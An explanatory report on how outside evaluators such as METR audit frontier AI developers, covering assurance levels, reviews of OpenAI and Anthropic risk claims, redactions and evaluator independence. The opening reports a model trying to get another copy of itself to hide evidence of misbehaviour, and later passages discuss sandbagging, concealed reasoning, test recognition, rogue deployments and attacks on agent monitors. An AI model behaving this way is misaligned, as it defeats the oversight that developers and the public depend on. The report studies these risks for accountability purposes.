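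Incident records show how a model behaves in real work. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared incidents from its internal use of the model. According to METR, in some of them the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But incident records include only what someone noticed. An auditor could estimate how many incidents were missed by planting fake ones. If the monitors catch 45 of 50 fakes and have recorded 90 real incidents, the true number is probably about 100, as long as the real ones are no harder to spot than the fakes.

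Checking a random sample of training data is a good way to judge a filter meant to remove, for example, dangerous virology. But a sample would almost certainly miss 100 test questions scattered among billions of documents. To find out whether the model has seen the questions in a test, the auditor should ask the developer to search all the data for them, preferably while the auditor watches.

Compute allocation is how a company divides its computing power among projects. An auditor can check whether the projects a company has disclosed account for its total computing power, but the records have to be very accurate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. A company with 100,000 of these chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so it could train a similar model with just under 1% of that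 time. The largest models need far more computing power and would be harder to hide.

Decision records show who approved a release, and interviews can show whether those people felt free to refuse. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX on the US regulator's behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns, which the certificates they signed would not have shown.

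For models used only inside the company, it matters when outsiders get access as well as whether they get it. METR received GPT-5 shortly before its release in 2025 and pointed out that if it had found serious risks from internal use or theft, the best time to act would already have passed. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes asking whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. An outsider would have to answer that question while the company is still developing the models.

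### Four levels of assurance

Each AI Assurance Level (AAL) in Brundage and colleagues' scheme includes the access from the levels below it. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, filters on or off, chain of thought, output probabilities, some documents about the tested system | Private tests, limited attacks on the safeguards, document review, interviews with key staff | Possible now |
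| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, compute and decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some internal tests, looking for sandbagging, confirming that the tested model is the one in use, comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all training data, detailed compute records, the right to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring, reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
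| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, inspections at short notice | Several independent audit teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the verification tools themselves | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the top two levels cost several million dollars a year. Even several million dollars a year would be a tiny expense for a company worth $1.5 trillion, so staff time, secrecy and delay are probably bigger obstacles than the fee.

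An audit at the lower two levels can find mistakes but will rarely find fraud. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they gather much more evidence themselves, but they look at samples and assume the rest is similar.

Checking a random sample of logs works well for catching careless errors. Suppose 5% of a company's 1,000 test logs contain a scoring error. An auditor who picks 60 logs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But if the company ran one alarming test and deleted every trace of it from the logs, the auditor could read all the remaining logs and find nothing wrong. The auditor might still discover a clumsy fraud if an employee mentioned the test or the compute records didn't match the logs, but that would depend on luck.

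At the upper two levels, auditors also have to establish that the company has left nothing important out. The technology for this isn't ready. AAL-3 requires compute records with cryptographic proof of their origin, and AAL-4 requires hardware that can prove what it has been running. An AAL-3 audit also needs several accredited firms working together for years, paid by someone other than the company they are auditing, but in early 2026 there were only a few specialised evaluators. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Their dates for both assumed that significant investment would start soon.

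Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that conduct or promote such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Brundage's own AVERI. They stand to gain if companies commission more audits, which is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend. Their statements about the limits of audits are easier to trust, because admitting that the affordable levels can miss fraud doesn't help to sell audits.

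Evaluators can also check some claims without a full audit of the company. To check whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, they mostly need access to the chatbot. Company records matter much more for claims about internal use, theft or how the company made a decision. Two pieces of work from 2025 show what outsiders can do with a small part of this evidence.

### OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5

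METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5's reasoning model in 2025 and tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to sabotage AI development, keep itself running outside human control, or make AI researchers more than ten times faster.

METR's tests alone could not rule out that the model was hiding its abilities. An automated monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but in one run GPT-5 correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR therefore asked OpenAI about things that only the company could know. The GPT-5 system card, published by OpenAI, summarises some of the answers:

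- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend for the amount of computing power used in training.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It knew of no prompting techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

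The second answer was especially useful because METR had relied on the chain of thought to look for signs of sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the questions an "assurance checklist" and says the answers made METR more confident in its results.

The public has had only summaries. According to a comment by Sato on the forum LessWrong, METR's published report omits the checklist's exact wording and some other details, but the redactions did not affect its conclusions.

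In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a similar summary. This time OpenAI asserted that it had shared with METR any tools or techniques known to drastically improve performance, whereas for GPT-5 it had asserted that it knew of none. The November statement could be true even if OpenAI had several such tools. Since both are summaries, the difference in wording may not reflect a real change, but readers can't check without the originals. METR said it had assumed the November statements were true and had not independently verified them.

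### How to check an assertion

A company's unverified assertion can still be useful if the company is honest. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer's training taught a model to hide bad reasoning, and that an honest developer would notice and admit this 80% of the time if it had happened. If such a developer denies it, the evaluator should lower the estimate to about 1% (0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01). If the developer would deny it whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 5%.

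An auditor has to check a developer's claim against evidence. If the developer says it did not score the model's chain of thought during training, the auditor could read the scoring code to see whether it took the model's reasoning into account. The auditor could then use the training logs to confirm that the developer ran that code. These checks might reveal a mistake that nobody at the company knew about, such as a scoring program that read the reasoning by accident.

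The claim about the trend is easier to check. OpenAI could give the evaluator its compute figures and test scores for earlier models, and the evaluator could plot them and see whether GPT-5 fits the trend.

The claim of "no known evidence" is harder to verify because it depends on who was asked. An auditor could find out which teams OpenAI consulted, talk privately to people on the other teams, and search the internal test results. One contradictory result would refute the claim, but finding none would only make it more believable.

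In November OpenAI also said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not perform security-critical functions without "some human oversight". An auditor could check the model's permissions, pick 20 security-critical actions from the logs, and ask who had reviewed each one and when. But "some human oversight" is vague, and one engineer approving hundreds of actions an hour might meet it, so OpenAI and the auditor would have to agree on what counts as oversight before looking at the logs.

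It would also help if each assertion came with a date, the name of the person responsible, and a list of what they had checked. Financial auditors already collect signed statements from managers. A signed statement can still be false, but then the signer has to explain why. Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count it against a company if it refuses to provide evidence without a good reason.

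### The gpt-oss review

The second piece of work concerned gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with weights that anyone can download. OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or stop people from training it further, so it needed to know whether criminals could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology or cyberattacks.

OpenAI's researchers tried this themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. OpenAI concluded that even these versions did not reach the High capability level in its Preparedness Framework.

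OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review this method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that a review made more sense than having outsiders run the experiment, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise. That seems reasonable for an experiment on this scale, and the review let the reviewers improve it before OpenAI ran the final version.

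The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers. OpenAI limited the scope of the review to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and possible to carry out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

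OpenAI reports that it received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency. The changes included:

- more training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols
- a new test of that skill, using unpublished protocols
- separate figures for refusals and for other failures
- a clearer description of the attacker that OpenAI had in mind.

The new test was probably the most valuable change. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA. METR worried that a model's whole rating might depend on that one test. On the new test, gpt-oss-120b again scored below the expert threshold, so OpenAI's conclusion depended less on ProtocolQA.

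OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best one. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further gain. The second was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model was High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed. The third was to compare how open and closed models refuse, which OpenAI thought would reveal little. Publishing these reasons was good practice because it lets other experts judge them.

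METR made 17 of the recommendations. It reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of them, but METR's own table lists only eight. The difference is probably METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model as High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed.

OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning cutoffs set in advance, but did not reveal what they were, why it had chosen them, or how it had registered them. METR could therefore help improve the measurement, but could not check whether the result was below OpenAI's threshold.

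METR also could not publish a comparison of the early draft and the final paper, which it had written to show how OpenAI had responded on this point. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison.

SecureBio reviewed the method and also tested a maliciously trained version of gpt-oss-120b. It found the model generally more capable than DeepSeek's R1, an open model from China, but weaker than o3. OpenAI's claim about biology therefore had some support from tests that OpenAI had not run itself. But without the pass marks, an outsider still couldn't say how close the model was to High. METR suggests that developers could show their current thresholds to outside reviewers, or publish them, before each round of testing begins.

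## What METR found at Anthropic as its access changed

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic in a pilot assessment of four companies. METR also published five reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and its access varied a lot. For one review it had only a document, and for another it had staff working at the company for eleven weeks.

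Access may not explain every difference between the reviews, because the models, the claims and the reviewers also changed, and Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research during the same period. The reviews are more useful for working out what each finding depended on than for isolating the effect of access.

### The pilot report

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial version of what later became its risk reports. It dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that the conclusion would hold for future models within a defined scope. METR could only check the reasoning behind the claim about future models, because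 those models did not exist yet.

Anthropic (2025) gave METR both full and redacted drafts and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. It had removed some passages because they could help people misuse its models, and others because they were commercially sensitive and the public would gain too little from seeing them. METR's review is a useful check because readers of the public version can't tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

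According to an Anthropic researcher's account in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, METR could also ask many parts of the company for information directly. METR disputed some details but agreed that the risk was very low. A separate team inside Anthropic saw the same information, disagreed with some of the framing and reached the same conclusion. Two reviews reduce the chance of a reasoning error, but give less protection against faults in the evidence both reviewers used.

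### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and published both reviews. If METR had published only the later review, readers would not have learned of any faults that Anthropic fixed between versions, and would have thought better of the original than it deserved. OpenAI had not let METR publish a similar comparison after the gpt-oss review.

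Anthropic gave METR a version of its report that included five passages missing from the public one. METR (2026) also used its own time horizon measurements of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and early results from tests it had not yet released. These gave it an independent impression of how capable recent Claude models were and how often they cheated. A reviewer who had read only Anthropic's report would have had to rely on the company's account of both.

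METR's own evidence mattered even more in May, when METR (2026) reviewed a different argument about the same model. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

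The sample size matters. Suppose 20 employees answer and none of them thinks the model could replace a researcher. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, up to about 14% of all staff could still think so (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a survey of every employee would only show what they believe, and they might be wrong about what the model can do.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In the example, correcting this would raise the upper limit only from 14% to about 15%. But someone can find the mistake only by comparing the summary with the answers, and it makes the rest of the summary look less reliable.

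METR's most important objection was probably that Anthropic's argument addressed only whether the model could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could fully automate it, and that this could be dangerous too. Six months later, the main dispute between them was about this kind of acceleration.

METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The absence of such reports is decent evidence because many people outside Anthropic were using the model. It would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

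Anthropic prepared changes in response. METR also reviewed those changes, but recommended that people read its original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

### A review from the report alone

METR's fourth review, which covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, came with less access and weaker rights than one might expect by that date. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it.

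Anthropic did not use either right. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, but says it changed none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about the review published on 20 October, but less so about the arrangement, because if Anthropic had vetoed a review under these terms, the public might never have known it existed.

A careful reader can still learn a lot from an internal report. The section mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". One of its eight claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. Each line alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how well they combine.

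Suppose a model passes three checks, each of which cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. If the checks are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 27. But if a misaligned model could pass all three by recognising that it was being tested, the second and third add very little, and the odds fall by little more than a factor of three. A reviewer can spot this kind of problem just by reading the evidence.

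Other claims are much harder to check that way. Anthropic argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment, and it describes its monitoring in an appendix, but readers can't tell from a description whether the monitors work. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, so METR did have some separate experience with the monitoring.

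### The early warning threshold

The fifth review, published on 5 November, returned to automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is very likely the threshold that Anthropic's policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026:

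1. Anthropic observes or expects that the overall capabilities of its models are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The cause is plausibly that AI is automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be otherwise. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems.

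The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

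So the two sides disagreed only slightly about the number. If the estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3 and normally distributed errors, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above two. If Anthropic is right that the estimate is probably too high, and the best guess is 1.8, the chance is still about 25%. Someone could reasonably say both that the threshold had probably not been crossed and that it plausibly had.

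Anthropic and METR disagree about how to handle that uncertainty. Anthropic seems to have treated the threshold as crossed only once its best estimate reached two. That is a natural way to read a numerical limit, and it avoids raising an alarm every time an estimate comes close. But METR's reading better suits an early warning, which is meant to let people prepare before a danger arrives. A 25% chance that the threshold has been crossed seems high enough to disclose.

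METR could also consistently agree that the risk was low, because the threshold measures how fast AI is improving, and models can improve quickly while still being unable to cause a catastrophe. When METR studied Anthropic in the autumn, AI was still mainly helping people do research, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

Anthropic changed its public position soon afterwards, telling investors in the documents for its November share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

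### Could an outsider have reached this finding?

Someone with only the public report could have become suspicious. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that Anthropic's figures showed capabilities growing at an increasing rate, even though the company said progress had not doubled. A reader could also have noticed that "not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with a factor of 1.9.

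But it would have been hard to take the argument further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models also fitted a less worrying explanation, with a single jump at the Mythos model and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits the scores once the company's unreleased models are included. Even some well-informed outsiders expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

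An outsider could therefore have said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, since "plausibly" is not a high bar. But if Anthropic had answered that its internal data put the figure below two, the outsider would have had no reply. METR could have replied that Anthropic itself had privately said it was plausible that the threshold had been crossed.

This finding seems to have needed surprisingly little access, because the private risk report contained the central estimate, the admission that it might be too low, and the figures behind the 1.97. A competent reviewer with that document and a few days would probably have noticed the difference between the two versions. They would have needed deeper access to judge whether Anthropic's estimate was sound.

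The public also learned about this late, since METR's review appeared almost four months after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made nearly eight months of progress at the old rate in that time.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger project that produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

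The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, records of computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa writes that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

One of the most useful things METR learned was simply the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. METR could then put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Anyone who tracks only public launches will miss a model that staff have been using for months to build the next one.

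METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The results depended a good deal on how METR did the analysis.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how difficult the test tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
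| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence the public can't see | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the first row looks more precise than it is, because it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models to include. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fitted the data about equally well.

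METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the third row. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would be a reason to lower the main estimate.

METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year in METR's baseline period, but by 12 in the fastest sustained period. A current rise of 20 points a year would be twice METR's baseline but only about 1.7 times the policy's. METR's "about twice" is therefore not quite enough to show that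 Anthropic had met the first condition.

For the second condition, METR had to work out what was causing the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried many more. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the change was due to AI.

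Given METR's two central figures, whether Anthropic has reached a factor of two depends on whether the claim compares its current pace with its earlier pace or with the pace it would have without AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be about 1.2. Anthropic would be improving its models twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67).

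Staff gave a very different number in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure also measures something else, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the result.

Cotra uses a simple model to show that the two numbers could both be right. AI models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate and supplies between a third and a half of normal progress, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the pace of discovery depends on the square root of each. To make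 discoveries three times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

This is close to 12, but the match is not strong confirmation, because Cotra says the answer could be much higher or lower. The calculation is more useful as a warning that an auditor who heard employees say they were 12 times faster might conclude the company was far past a factor of two, when it might be right at the threshold.

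### Employee-like access

While this project was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team broader, "employee-like access". The company wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but said that some of the relevant information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Its solution was to show the information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

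The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

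This should help when outsiders don't know what to ask for, a problem that formal requests for documents can't solve. Someone who talks to staff every day may hear about an odd test result that nobody thought to put in a report, or learn which dashboard the company's own risk team checks first. But six people can follow only a small part of what happens at a company of Anthropic's size, so they still have to choose where to look.

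The publication terms are also much better than in the October review. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

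Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's November assessment shows that a company can give an evaluator access and still keep important evidence from the public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

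There was a serious reason to redact the evidence, which was about what makes AI research go faster. Publishing it could have helped competitors speed up, which is what worries many of Anthropic's critics. But Anthropic would also benefit from keeping such information from its competitors whether or not it was dangerous. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

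METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can examine the benchmark analysis and see how the estimate changes with the assumptions. They can't examine the case for the claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too. These two findings probably matter most for predicting what happens next.

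Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case for acceleration than the one it could publish. This may be right, since METR's overall estimate rested partly on the hidden evidence. But METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, and METR's team was not unanimous about the main estimate. News reports mostly left out this uncertainty. AP (2026), for example, led with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

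The assessment does not seem to have followed the publication terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. For both of METR's November publications, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, not just narrow categories of it, although METR could say whether its findings depended on what was redacted.

It is unclear how much more the public would have seen under the new terms. Model architecture is one of the protected categories, and Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. If the protected categories also cover that information, Anthropic could remove much of the same evidence again, but METR would be free to say whether it thought Anthropic had a good reason for removing it.

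## Standing: independence and the right to publish

Evaluators with excellent access may find a serious mistake but have no right to publish it, or may hesitate to publish it because they want the company to invite them back. Outsiders can judge how free an evaluator was to speak if they know who chose the evaluator, who paid, who set the scope, whether the company could block or redact the findings, whether the evaluator could say that something was missing, and whether the company had to reply.

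A company's veto over publication can mislead the public even if every published review is accurate. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews of a company, three of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. Readers will see eight reviews, only one of them critical, and will think better of the company than they should.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is a good example because METR described the weaknesses of its own arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but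 could not have made it very hard to stop.

None of the four companies could veto the report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR gave the companies notice by sending them a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits after hearing their comments.

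But until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling the public. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and withdrawn, readers would not have found out. All four companies that METR named stayed to the end, but METR still had a reason to avoid upsetting them while they could leave.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It didn't tell them about the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. Removing these details probably didn't change the conclusions, but it left readers with less evidence for judging them.

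METR says its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it rarely pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor very relevant. Any careful editor might do the same, but an evaluator's judgement of relevance is harder to trust when the evaluator also wants to stay on good terms with the company.

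METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may be a bigger loss for the public, because a company with much weaker monitoring than its rivals would face more pressure to improve if people knew.

### How METR's terms have changed

METR used to have much weaker rights. In 2024 it said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as audits. The work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect release decisions. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, for example, it could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version.

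By late 2026 METR could publish far more, but its terms still varied from one piece of work to the next.

| Work | Could the company block it? | What could the company redact? | What could METR tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No, but it could withdraw silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant |
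| Misalignment review, 20 October | Yes | Anything | METR stated that there were none |
| Automated research review, 5 November | No veto mentioned | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators, announced 15 October | No | Narrow categories agreed in advance | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR thought them justified |

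The November review followed a transparency policy that METR had published on 14 October. Its main improvement on the May report is that METR secured the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about whether a finding depends on the redacted material.

The terms for embedded evaluators are even better, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, therefore overstates the terms a little by claiming in a headline that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators.

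### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding evaluators such as METR and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and there only for as long as Anthropic wants it.

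METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to step aside under similar rules. Whether it would have to depends on how close particular relationships are, which the disclosures don't show.

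METR can reply that its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. Staff are supposed to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be fairly cheap and would help settle the question of its independence.

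After Gyges wrote, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that friendship does not stop METR from contradicting the company. But METR agreed that the overall risk was low. A harder test would be a finding that gave Anthropic a strong reason to delay a profitable model.

Gyges is right that METR is too small to supervise Anthropic in general. It has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands. But a small team can check a specific claim. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

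METR also has money to grow. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would pay for about 140 person-years of work at $500,000 per person per year, or 47 people for three years. Finding suitable people is difficult because many of those who know how frontier models work have worked at the companies that build them. Hiring them would help with staffing but could strengthen METR's social ties to those companies.

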